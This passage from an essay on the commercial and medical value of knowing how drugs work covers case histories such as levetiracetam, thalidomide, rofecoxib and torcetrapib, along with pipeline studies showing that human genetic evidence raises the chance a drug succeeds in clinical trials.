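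Phenotypic discovery, in which nobody chooses a drug's target in advance, can still depend on knowing the cause of the disease. *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) describes the search for a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Geneticists had found that patients lack a working copy of one gene and have a near-duplicate that yields mostly an unstable protein. Two research groups used this finding to look for compounds that made cells produce more of the full-length protein, without specifying how the compounds should do so. One of the resulting drugs, risdiplam, won FDA approval in 2020.

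Drugs for cystic fibrosis have a similar history. Researchers knew which gene was faulty and screened compounds on cells that carried it. Unexpectedly, some of the compounds helped the faulty protein fold and reach the cell's surface. A combination of three drugs from this work, approved in 2019, can treat about 90% of patients. In both diseases, developers started from an understanding of the disease and learned how the drug worked later.

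Vincent and colleagues write that most researchers want to identify a compound's target because it helps them anticipate safety problems and plan trials, though they disagree about whether it is necessary before human trials begin. Vincent and colleagues also warn that knowing the target can mislead researchers. The hepatitis C drug daclatasvir acts on a viral protein called NS5A, but that alone didn't explain how the drug could work with less than one molecule for every thousand of the protein.

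### Large sales without an explanation

German doctors had used dimethyl fumarate against psoriasis for years before the biotechnology company Biogen developed it for multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in 2013 under the name Tecfidera. Its US label states that the mechanism of its effect in multiple sclerosis "is unknown" but, like modafinil's, also describes what researchers do know, for example that the drug activates a pathway that helps cells cope with oxidative stress.

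In one of Biogen's main trials, 27% of patients on the standard dose had a relapse within two years, compared with 46% on placebo. That result was enough for doctors to prescribe the drug and insurers to cover it. Biogen's revenue from the drug reached about $4.4 billion in 2019, the year before generic competition began in the United States.

Metformin has an even longer record. It is related to a compound in goat's rue, a plant used in folk medicine, and the French doctor Jean Sterne reported in 1957 that it lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1994, and a large British trial found in 1998 that it reduced deaths among overweight patients with type 2 diabetes. As Lowe describes, metformin went through trials, approval and many years of profitable sales before generic copies arrived, without anyone establishing its mechanism. When Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues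 finished their search in 2012, it was one of the most prescribed drugs in the world but still among those they could not match to a reasonable target.

AMPK, an enzyme that responds to a cell's energy supply, has long been the leading candidate for the molecule through which metformin works. But in 2010 a French-led team showed that metformin still lowered blood sugar in mice whose livers lacked the enzyme. According to its US label, the drug reduces the liver's production of glucose and makes the body more sensitive to insulin. Its mechanism could therefore be called known at the level of organs, but not at the level of molecules.

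So a drug can sell very well without an explanation of how it works, but these sales, like modafinil's, don't show whether buyers would have paid more for an explanation. Finding out would require comparing the prices of drugs with known and unknown mechanisms while holding constant their benefits, side effects, convenience and competition. That would be difficult because a drug with a known mechanism often differs from its rivals in other ways. For instance, it may come with a test that identifies the patients most likely to benefit, and an insurer that pays more for the drug may be paying for the better results.

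### Levetiracetam and its successor

Drugs already in use offer a more direct way to look at what understanding is worth, because we can ask what happened after someone worked out the mechanism. Levetiracetam, thalidomide and aspirin are among the best-known cases. They are well known partly because of how they turned out, and research into a drug's mechanism that leads nowhere rarely becomes famous, so these cases are not a sound basis for estimating an average return.

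Levetiracetam, sold as Keppra, is an epilepsy drug from the Belgian company UCB. It did nothing in the two standard animal screening tests for epilepsy drugs, but UCB's researchers noticed its effect in mice bred to have seizures in response to loud noise. The FDA approved it in 1999, before its target was known.

UCB paid for most of the work that followed. By 1995 its scientists knew that the drug attached to a particular site in brain tissue. In 2004 Berkley Lynch and colleagues, mostly at UCB, identified the site as SV2A, a protein in the tiny sacs from which nerve cells release chemical signals. Brain tissue from mice without SV2A didn't bind the drug. Among related compounds, those that bound SV2A more tightly also protected seizure-prone mice better.

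UCB then brought out brivaracetam, which binds SV2A at least ten times as tightly as levetiracetam does and was approved in Europe and the United States in 2016. UCB had filed for a patent covering brivaracetam in 2000, although people often describe the drug as the product of the 2004 discovery that levetiracetam binds to SV2A. Before anybody knew which protein formed the binding site, UCB could test whether new compounds attached to it, so even this fairly crude understanding was commercially useful.

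UCB profited from finding levetiracetam's target. Levetiracetam brought in more than €1 billion in 2008, the year generic versions reached the US market, and its successor, brivaracetam, was bringing in more than €500 million a year by 2023. UCB had a strong reason to pay for the research because it owned the first drug, knew the patent would expire, and could use the target to find a second.

The gain for patients is harder to judge. UCB's main trials compared brivaracetam with placebo, so they don't show whether it is better than levetiracetam, which is now cheap. According to brivaracetam's US label, adding it to levetiracetam gave no extra benefit. Some patients become irritable or aggressive on levetiracetam, and small studies suggest that many of them do better after switching to brivaracetam. That would be a real improvement, though probably for a minority of patients.

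Other researchers have also benefited, using a radioactive tracer that binds SV2A to estimate the density of connections between nerve cells in living people, including people with Alzheimer's disease. But padsevonil, a later UCB drug designed to act on SV2A, related proteins and a second kind of target, failed in a mid-stage epilepsy trial in 2020. UCB found another drug, brivaracetam, by looking for compounds that bind where levetiracetam does, yet according to its label, its precise mechanism is still not known.

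### Thalidomide and cereblon

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations, most visibly of the limbs, before the company withdrew it in West Germany in 1961. A few years later Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, found by accident that thalidomide relieved a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. In the 1990s other doctors found that it helped some patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

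The American company Celgene had its chemists work on related compounds. They had no target, so they chose compounds largely for their effects on immune cells. One was lenalidomide, which the FDA first approved in 2005. Vincent and colleagues put its 2020 sales at more than $12 billion. Bristol Myers Squibb had bought Celgene by then.

The explanation came in stages, beginning in 2010, five years after that first approval. Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues in Japan fixed thalidomide to magnetic beads, mixed the beads with extracts from human cells and examined which proteins stuck. One was cereblon. To check that binding to cereblon mattered, they gave zebrafish and chick embryos a version of the protein that thalidomide can't bind, and the drug then did much less damage to the growing fins and limbs.

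In 2014, two American teams explained lenalidomide's effect on cancer, which works in a way nobody had been looking for in a drug. Lenalidomide attaches to cereblon, part of the machinery that cells use to mark unwanted proteins for destruction. This changes which proteins cereblon marks, so the cell destroys two that myeloma cells need to survive.

University laboratories made the main discoveries, although Celgene's scientists joined Handa's group in a follow-up study of lenalidomide. Celgene and then Bristol Myers Squibb earned most of the money, and they would have earned much of it without the discoveries, because the drug was already approved and selling well. Patients would also have had much of the benefit, since thousands of people with myeloma were already taking lenalidomide before anyone knew of cereblon's role.

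The explanation has mattered more for later drug development. Drug companies now try to design compounds that steer a harmful protein into the cell's disposal system, which could let them attack proteins that ordinary drugs can't block. Vincent and colleagues report that researchers are exploring this intensively. Bristol Myers Squibb has also taken new drugs that act on cereblon into late-stage myeloma trials. If these efforts succeed, the 2010 discovery will be very valuable, with the value spread over many companies that didn't pay for it. The discovery has not yet made the older drugs safe in pregnancy, and doctors still prescribe thalidomide and lenalidomide under strict rules to prevent pregnancy.

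### Aspirin, the cyclooxygenase enzymes and rofecoxib

Bayer introduced aspirin in 1899. Many writers date the explanation of how it works to 1971, while Zittrain, who uses aspirin as an example of intellectual debt, dates it to 1995. The two dates refer to different discoveries.

In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane, at the Royal College of Surgeons in London, showed that aspirin stops tissue from making prostaglandins, a group of chemicals involved in pain, fever and inflammation. He used ground-up guinea pig lung, and the more aspirin he added, the fewer prostaglandins it produced. The enzyme that aspirin blocks became known as cyclooxygenase, or COX. In 1995 Patrick Loll and colleagues at the University of Chicago published the three-dimensional structure of the enzyme after it had reacted with a close relative of aspirin. The structure showed in atomic detail where the drug leaves a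 small chemical group and how that group blocks the channel that the enzyme's raw material has to pass through.

Aspirin had been out of patent for decades by 1971, so its manufacturers had little reason to pay for this research, and academic institutions did most of it. Patients got some of the benefit at very low cost. Aspirin permanently disables COX, and platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, can't make more of it. This is why a small daily dose is enough to make clots less likely, and doctors use it to prevent second heart attacks.

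The large profits came from a further discovery in the early 1990s, when several laboratories found that there are two COX enzymes. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, among other things, while COX-2 becomes more active in inflamed tissue. Most of the older painkillers block both enzymes, which seemed to explain why they relieve pain but also cause ulcers. In Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues' terms, COX-2 is the main target and COX-1 is the off-target that causes the ulcers. The obvious plan was to block only COX-2.

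Two drugs designed this way, Searle's celecoxib and Merck's rofecoxib, reached the US market in 1999. Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, which by 2003 brought in about $2.5 billion a year. Universities mostly received much less. Brigham Young University, where one of the discoverers of COX-2 worked, sued Pfizer, which by then owned celecoxib, and settled for $450 million in 2012.

The theory was right about the stomach. In a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had fewer than half as many serious stomach and gut problems as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had probably protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule that out.

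People who knew the biology had reason to worry even before this trial. In early 1999, Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that blocking COX-2 reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which discourages clotting, without reducing thromboxane, which encourages it. This was a plausible way for such a drug to cause heart attacks, but it was not proof. The question remained open until Merck ran a placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. Among roughly 2,600 patients, 46 of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

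Three years later the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from an observational study, and the estimate could be well off, but even a much lower number would mean that the drug harmed many patients even though its maker understood its target unusually well.

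Rofecoxib is often used as a warning against trusting mechanisms. This is partly fair, because Merck knew the drug's target and correctly explained one of its benefits, but could not tell from either how large the danger to the heart would be. However, further knowledge of the same biology gave the earliest clear reason to suspect the danger, and a company that took it seriously could have run the right trial sooner. COX-2 drugs have had a mixed history since. A trial of about 24,000 patients, published in 2016, found that moderate doses of celecoxib were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen, and doctors still prescribe it. Etoricoxib, a later COX-2 drug from Merck, was on sale in more than 80 countries when Santos and colleagues made their map, but the FDA had not approved it because of safety concerns.

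## Pipeline studies: what knowing the target does to success rates

Studies of whole pipelines include failed programmes, which case histories and counts of approved drugs leave out. The best-known ones compare programmes with and without human genetic evidence that the drug's target mattered in the disease.

People inherit slightly different versions of most genes, more or less at random, so comparing their health is close to running a clinical trial without giving anyone a drug. If people with a less active version of some protein rarely get heart disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well protect others too. This evidence comes from humans, whereas most of what a company knows about a new drug before phase I comes from cells and animals.

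In Mendelian diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, a fault in a single gene causes the illness, and researchers usually know which gene it is. For common diseases, they rely on genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which look for DNA variants whose frequency differs between people with and without a disease. Most of these variants change the risk only slightly. They also tend to lie outside protein-coding DNA, so researchers often don't know which gene they affect.

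### How researchers match drugs to genes

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They started with Pharmaprojects, a commercial database of drug programmes, and kept those added since 2000 that tested a single drug with a known human target. They then merged programmes with the same target and indication (the disease the drug is meant to treat), which left 29,476 target–indication pairs.

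The researchers collected 81,939 links between a gene and a trait from several genetic databases. The names of traits and indications often differ slightly, so they translated both into a standard medical vocabulary and scored the similarity of each trait to each indication from 0 to 1. A pair has genetic support if the gene for the drug's target is linked to a trait whose similarity to the indication is at least 0.8. By this definition, 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%, had support.

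Relative success is then a simple ratio:

relative success = (share of supported pairs that advance) ÷ (share of unsupported pairs that advance)

The ratio from phase I to the market was 2.6 overall and 3.7 when the support came from Mendelian diseases. The overall ratio was above 2 in 11 of 17 areas of medicine and above 3 in four, including metabolic and respiratory disease.

Genetic support made little difference in phase I, which mostly tests safety. The ratio was 1.08 there, compared with 1.57 for getting from phase II to phase III and 1.28 for getting from phase III to approval. These multiply to about 2.2, not 2.6, probably because the two calculations treat unfinished programmes differently. We would expect this pattern across phases if genetics helps companies choose drugs that work, since phases II and III test whether they do.

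Suppose that 8% of programmes without genetic support reach the market. At 2.6 times that rate, 20.8% of supported programmes would. A company would then need, on average, 12.5 unsupported programmes for each launch, but only 4.8 supported ones. Most of the failures it avoided would be in phases II and III, the expensive phases.

The estimate of the cost of a poorly understood mechanism assumed that understanding raises the chance that a drug works from 10% to 50%. Genetic support seems to raise it from 10% to only 26%. On the same assumptions, about 7% of positive trials would be false with genetic support, compared with 20% without it. This comparison is rough because the 2.6-fold increase applies to all of clinical development, not just the final trial, but it suggests that the assumed increase was too big and that the benefit is still large.

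The 2.6 figure is the advantage of having evidence that a drug's target affects the disease. It doesn't measure the advantage of knowing the target, because every pair in the analysis had a known target. A company with such evidence may still have little idea how the target affects the disease. Modafinil's makers had a good candidate for its target, but by this measure that alone would have given them no advantage.

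### Whether the figure holds up

Two of the four researchers, Matthew Nelson and Jeffery Painter, also worked on an earlier estimate. In *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*, Nelson, Tipney and colleagues (2015) found genetic support for 2.0% of drug mechanisms at the preclinical stage and 8.2% of those behind approved drugs. They concluded that choosing genetically supported targets could double the success rate in clinical development.

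King, Davis and Degner (2019), who all worked at the drug company AbbVie, tested this more strictly in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* They took the earlier team's 2013 labels and checked which programmes advanced over the next five years. Mendelian evidence predicted which ones would get from phase II to phase III. GWAS evidence did not clearly predict anything, and in one comparison the programmes that had it did worse.

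King and colleagues found that GWAS evidence was nearly as useful as Mendelian evidence when they counted only variants that probably change the protein itself, which makes it fairly clear which gene is responsible. Minikel and colleagues also found that relative success rose with confidence in the choice of gene. So the 2015 estimate held up, but mainly when researchers knew which gene was responsible.

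A more detailed account of the biology doesn't always predict better, though. Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery*, took 992 finished target–indication pairs in which the target's gene lay near a GWAS variant for the disease. They compared three ways of deciding which nearby gene a variant affects:

- The crudest method is to pick the nearest gene. Targets that it picked had 3.76 times the odds of reaching the market that other targets had.
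- A machine-learning score from Open Targets, a partnership of research institutes and drug companies, did about as well, at 3.40.
- The last method looks for signs that the same variant also changes how active a gene is. This sounds like better evidence of mechanism, but it did not predict approval at all (0.90). Of the 34 targets that it picked and the nearest-gene rule did not, only one led to a marketed drug.

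Other teams have looked for kinds of genetic evidence that predict success especially well. *The impact on clinical success from the 23andMe cohort*, a 2024 preprint by Wang, Karagounis and colleagues, used data from about 7.5 million customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, who reported their own illnesses. Adding these data to the public sources raised the number of clinical-stage pairs with genetic support from 779 to 1,443. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) considered how many diseases each gene affects.

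| Evidence linking the target to the disease | Relative success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any genetic support | 2.6 | Minikel and colleagues |
| A Mendelian disease | 3.7 | Minikel and colleagues |
| GWAS of 23andMe customers | 2.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| A very rare variant, or one that more than doubles the odds of disease | About 4 | Wang and colleagues |
| A variant that alters the protein, in a gene linked to two to five areas of medicine | 4.8 | Tsepilov and colleagues |

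The fourth row contradicts Minikel and colleagues, who found that neither the rarity of a variant nor the size of its effect made a difference. Wang and colleagues think smaller datasets contained too few rare variants to reveal the pattern. The last row is probably somewhat optimistic, because a rule that fits the record of past drugs usually does less well on new ones. But the rule has a sensible basis, since genes that affect many diseases turned up more often in programmes that companies had stopped for safety reasons. This fits *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025), which found that a side effect is twice as likely when genetics links the drug's target to a similar trait.

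The most useful check on the headline figure comes from Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*. They work for GERO, a Singapore company, and wrote open software that repeats the analysis. On the original drug data they got between 2.6 and 2.8, depending on how they treated unfinished programmes. They got 2.9 from one carefully edited public source of trial data, but about 1.5 when they pooled several public trial registries.

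Part of that fall follows from the higher approval rate in the pooled data, where 36% of pairs counted as approved, compared with 14% in the smaller set. If 36% of unsupported pairs succeed, a ratio of 2.6 would require about 94% of supported ones to succeed, which is hardly possible. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the pooled registries' broad and imprecise records of which diseases each drug was for. That seems right, since far fewer than 36% of drug programmes succeed. But it also means that the size of the advantage depends on who compiled the list of drugs, so 2.6 is best read as between two and three.

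### Genetic evidence that arrived after the drug

A more basic objection is that much of the genetic support did not exist when companies chose their targets. Minikel and colleagues had launch dates for 38 marketed pairs with GWAS support. For 18 of them, that evidence first appeared in the year of the launch or later. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore considers it unclear how much genetics would help a company choose targets in advance.

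Late evidence provides a cleaner test in one respect, because nobody could have chosen the drug, or given it a bigger budget, based on a finding that didn't exist yet. The main concern is that a drug's success may have made researchers more likely to link its target to the disease.

This could happen when researchers look for associations, if they pay more attention to famous genes, or when they decide which gene a variant affects. The first is unlikely to explain much because GWAS scan the whole genome, and *Human genetics as a model for target validation* notes that GWAS evidence alone gave a ratio of 1.8 in the 2015 data. The second is a concern for Open Targets, which trained its machine-learning score partly on genes known from pharmacology, so a successful drug might have helped its own target count as supported. The nearest-gene rule uses no such information, and it predicted approval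 at least as well. Ji and colleagues note that companies may have favoured nearest genes in the past, and they tried to correct for this by adjusting for each target's popularity.

The best answer is to use only evidence that was available at the time. King and colleagues did this for Mendelian diseases, and the advantage remained even when they excluded targets with earlier approvals for similar diseases. *Clinical Advancement Forecasting*, a preprint by Czech, Wojdyla and colleagues from the drug-discovery company Related Sciences, goes further, using a model trained on several kinds of dated evidence. The model's top-ranked 2% of target–disease pairs were as much as four to five times as likely to get past phase II. That is encouraging, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the matter. A company would have to pick some targets with genetics and others without it, then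 treat them all identically.

Commercial interests are common in this literature. Deerfield, an American healthcare investment firm, paid for the 2024 study, and all four authors were its employees or consultants. 23andMe had a reason to show that its data were valuable. But anyone can download the data and code behind the 2.6, and outsiders have reproduced it. An investor also has less reason to exaggerate than a seller of data, because it loses money if it believes a false number. These ties give more reason to doubt the larger claims for special subsets of evidence, which outsiders have checked less.

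### Why companies used it so little

Companies had barely moved towards genetically supported programmes by the end of 2022, when Minikel and colleagues collected their drug data. Of the pairs then in clinical trials, 4.8% had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of the pairs that companies had abandoned, and the difference could easily be chance. One would expect a larger shift if supported programmes really are two to three times as likely to succeed.

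Even that small difference may not reflect any change in how companies choose targets. If they chose exactly as before, abandoned pairs should still have slightly less support than active ones, because some of the supported pairs succeeded and left the pool. With the illustrative success rates of 20.8% and 8%, if 4.8% of all programmes entering trials had support, 4.2% of the failures would have it, which is close to the observed figures.

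Of the targets that companies had already taken into human trials, 1,147 had genetic support for at least one disease. Companies had tried only 373 of these, about a third, for any disease with support. Across all 1,147, they had put 17 times as much effort into unsupported diseases as into supported ones, even though drugs for these targets had 82% higher odds of advancing in a supported disease.

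The ratio of 17 to 1 is less surprising when compared with chance. Only 0.69% of all possible combinations of gene and disease have genetic support, compared with 6.9% of the combinations that companies have taken into trials. So companies choose supported combinations about ten times as often as they would by picking at random, presumably because other biological evidence often agrees with the genetic evidence. Companies still haven't tried a great many of the supported combinations.

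The untried combinations are probably mostly untried because the evidence is new. Most of the supported combinations come from GWAS, largely from the five years before the analysis. Drugs that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 years to reach approval. At that pace, an association published in 2018 would lead to a trial in 2031 and a drug in 2039. Recent evidence doesn't explain why the lag was so long, but the few examples come mainly from Mendelian diseases, and newer methods may be faster.

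Another explanation is that chemists can't make a drug against most proteins. That helps explain why companies have tried only 1.1% of all supported combinations, but it can't explain much of the 17 to 1 ratio, because every target in that comparison already had a drug in trials. Chemistry may still explain some of the ratio. Blocking a protein is usually easier than making it more active, but it won't help if the genetic evidence links the disease to an underactive protein. The analysis didn't account for whether a drug needed to block the protein or make it more active, so some of the supported combinations it counted as neglected may have been useless to the companies that had the drugs.

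Crowding could also erase the advantage of good evidence, because each company gains less when all of them chase the same few promising targets. But crowding doesn't appear to be general. If it were, active programmes would have much more genetic support than abandoned ones, and they don't. Something like it may have happened in cancer, where companies had taken into trials 44% of the genetically supported combinations involving kinases, a family of enzymes that are relatively easy to block.

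The evidence for the remaining explanation, incentives, is more indirect. Marketed targets with genetic support tend to have fewer approved uses. Drugs that act on many of the most widely used targets, such as the receptor for steroid drugs, relieve inflammation, pain or low mood in many different diseases without treating the cause. Of 450 marketed targets, 42 account for 39% of all approved pairs. A company that owns such a drug can keep finding new uses for it, and doing so doesn't mean it is neglecting evidence.

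Companies may also prefer to rely on a rival's successful drug, which is much better proof that a target works than any genetic association. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* (Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer new targets have been entering clinical trials each year, as companies look for new uses and new kinds of drug for old targets. The first company to test a new target based on published genetics takes most of the risk, and its competitors learn the result for almost nothing.

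Drug companies may be using genetics more. They have developed cholesterol drugs against PCSK9, a target found through genetics, and some have bought genetics companies. Falaguera and colleagues dated the evidence for 433 targets that first led to an approved drug after 2000. Until about 2015, the main evidence linking a target to its disease tended to appear after the approval, and since then it has tended to appear before. This doesn't establish that the evidence guided the choice of target, because a company makes that choice perhaps ten years before approval, and the evidence could appear long after the choice but still before the approval. The shift also partly reflects the growth in genetic data. The researchers acknowledge this but also see signs that the industry relies more on such data.

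Some much higher figures for the use of genetics come from looser definitions. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had human genetic support. Falaguera and colleagues found direct genetic evidence for only 23% of their new targets, or 44% if they included indirect evidence, such as a link through a related protein. They also cite a count of up to 47 first-in-class drugs, outside cancer, that were directly inspired by genetic observations, which is a small fraction of all the drugs approved in the same period.

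### What AstraZeneca and Pfizer found in their own pipelines

Drug companies know things about their programmes that no public database records, such as why each one ended. Two of them have published reviews.

Pfizer's review came out in 2012 in *Drug Discovery Today*. Paul Morgan and colleagues looked at 44 programmes that had reached a decision in phase II. For each, they asked whether the drug got to the part of the body where it had to act, whether it bound to its target there, and whether binding had the expected biological effect. They called these the "three pillars of survival". Eight of the 14 programmes with good evidence on all three went on to phase III, compared with none of the 12 with the weakest evidence.

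Most of the failures were due to lack of efficacy. In 43% of cases, Pfizer could not tell whether the trial had tested the mechanism properly. Suppose a drug for depression fails and nobody knows whether enough of it reached the brain. The company can't tell whether to give up on the target or try a better compound, so it has paid for a phase II trial and learned very little. Success rates don't capture this part of the value of understanding, which is that it helps a company learn from a drug that fails.

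In AstraZeneca's 2014 review, David Cook and colleagues examined 142 of the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and organized the lessons into a "5R" framework: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Of the projects with some genetic link between target and disease, 73% were active or successful in phase II, compared with 43% of the others. The ratio, 1.7, is close to the 1.57 that Minikel and colleagues found for the same stage. The company had also been rewarding its scientists for the number of compounds they put forward, which encouraged them to advance weak projects.

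In 2018 a second AstraZeneca team reported that after the company adopted the framework, the share of drug candidates that made it through phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Pfizer has similarly claimed that its success rate from first human trial to approval rose from 2% in 2010 to 21% in 2020.

These improvements are very large, but comparing one company before and after a reform can't show that better understanding caused them. AstraZeneca also cut the number of its projects, changed its leadership and closed research sites in those years, and only some of the five Rs concern mechanism. Both companies started with success rates below the industry average, and a company that reforms after an unusually bad run will tend to improve whatever it does. The companies' own employees wrote the reports, and a company whose reform had failed would probably not have published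 one.

The comparisons between projects within each review are more convincing, because those projects had the same management and ran over roughly the same period. However, the comparisons cover few projects, and the reviewers knew how the projects had turned out when they graded the evidence. The results do agree with those of the much larger studies of genetic support.

### Output per dollar fell while biology advanced

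The longest-running evidence seems to show the opposite. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues showed in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law (the steady doubling of components on a computer chip). Over the same sixty years, biologists worked out the structure of DNA, learned to clone genes and sequenced the human genome. If understanding makes drugs cheaper to develop, the rise in their cost needs explaining.

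Other changes are part of the explanation. Scannell and his colleagues thought it a serious obstacle that a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. They also blamed increasingly cautious regulators and companies that added staff and spending too freely. Understanding could have helped throughout, but not enough to offset these changes.

It also matters that few programmes had the kind of understanding that predicts success. If 5% of programmes have genetic support and succeed 20.8% of the time, while the rest succeed 8% of the time, the average success rate is 8.6%, compared with 8% if none had support. An improvement that small would be undetectable against an 80-fold decline. King and colleagues cite an estimate, based on the 2015 doubling, that raising the share of supported drugs in development from 15% to 50% would cut the direct cost of each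 launch by about 22%, though with a wide margin of error.

But Scannell and his colleagues also thought the industry had put too much faith in molecular biology and in testing huge numbers of compounds against isolated targets. In a later paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can be worth more than testing ten times as many compounds. By that standard, much of what companies learned about targets was of little use, because it came from tests that predicted poorly. Genetic evidence does better, probably because it comes from people who have the disease.

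The decline may also have stopped. Ji and colleagues note that the industry still produced less than one new drug per billion dollars in 2018, but that its efficiency may be starting to improve for the first time since 1950, partly because of human genetics.

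## Experiments that tested claims about mechanism

Pipeline studies can show that some kinds of evidence correlate with success, but not that a particular explanation of how a drug works is true. Testing an explanation requires an experiment that could prove it wrong. Medicine has several good experiments of this kind, and some contradicted people who were confident they knew how their drugs worked.

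### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often leaves damaged muscle that sets off extra heartbeats. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly from a complete breakdown of the heart's rhythm. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave such patients encainide, flecainide and other drugs that suppress the extra beats. The drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives.

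The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US government, tested this. Researchers enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They randomly assigned a patient to a drug or a placebo only if a drug had already suppressed that patient's extra beats. So by the standard doctors then used, treatment had already worked in every patient they randomized.

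The trial's safety board stopped both encainide and flecainide in April 1989. According to the final count in NEJM Clinician, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). In the first two weeks of a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who didn't.

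Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices. A doctor with 20 such heart attack patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months on the drugs and probably one without them.

The final report on encainide and flecainide, in 1991, left the extra deaths unexplained. Both drugs slow the spread of the electrical signal through the heart, and a common theory is that this makes a fatal rhythm more likely when part of the heart is short of blood. Non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. The drugs may have made heart attacks deadlier without making them more frequent.

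Philosophers of medicine still argue about what the trial implies. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the standard reading, by Jeremy Howick, that doctors should trust trial statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman disagrees because he thinks the drug industry's money had badly distorted the evidence doctors relied on. Holman has a point, but a company's money could distort a mechanistic argument this easily only because nobody had yet run the trial to test it.

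### Why surrogate endpoints mislead

In CAST, extra heartbeats were the surrogate endpoint, the measurement that stood in for survival. Researchers use surrogates because they give an answer sooner and with fewer patients. The problem is easiest to see if we split up a drug's effect:

total effect on deaths = (drug's effect on the surrogate × surrogate's effect on deaths) + drug's effect on deaths by every other route

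A trial with a surrogate endpoint measures only the drug's effect on the surrogate. Estimates of how the surrogate affects deaths, and of how the drug affects deaths by other routes, come from what people believe about the disease and the drug. If the surrogate is a sign of the disease and doesn't cause the deaths, changing it won't prevent them. If it is a cause, the drug may still do more harm by another route than it prevents by changing the surrogate.

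When a regulator approves a drug because it improves a surrogate, or an insurer pays for it on that basis, they are relying on a theory about mechanism. Sometimes that theory is well supported. Many different drugs that lower blood pressure have also prevented strokes, which is strong evidence that the pressure itself matters. But that evidence can't rule out that the next drug will have a harmful side effect.

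### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib failed on both counts. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles. People with high HDL cholesterol have less heart disease on average, and people with high LDL cholesterol have more, so a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL looked very promising. Several studies had also linked an inherited, underactive form of CETP to less heart disease.

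In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%, as Pfizer had designed the drug to do. But heart attacks, strokes and similar events were 25% more frequent than with atorvastatin alone, and deaths from any cause were 58% more frequent. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, which a much smaller trial could easily have missed. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug in December 2006.

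Blood tests pointed to an off-target effect. Patients on torcetrapib had more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium, which tends to raise blood pressure. Their sodium was up, their potassium was down, and their systolic blood pressure had risen by 5.4 mmHg. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that torcetrapib had also raised systolic pressure, by 2.8 mmHg, in a trial that used ultrasound to follow the arteries of 900 people with inherited high cholesterol.

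*High-Density Lipoprotein* describes how torcetrapib raised blood pressure even in rats, which don't make the protein CETP. The drug must therefore have raised their blood pressure by acting on something else.

This doesn't show that the rise in blood pressure killed the patients. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose pressure rose more had a lower death rate. But among patients on the drug, deaths were more frequent in those whose potassium fell furthest, which is consistent with aldosterone causing harm. Both patterns come from comparing patients after the fact, so neither is strong evidence.

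*High-Density Lipoprotein* also argues against blaming the off-target effect for everything. If the HDL theory had been right, such a large rise in HDL should have prevented a great many deaths, and the off-target effect would have had to be implausibly strong to cancel that benefit and cause extra deaths too. A simpler explanation is that raising HDL did little or nothing. Companies were able to test this with three later drugs that block CETP but don't share torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone.

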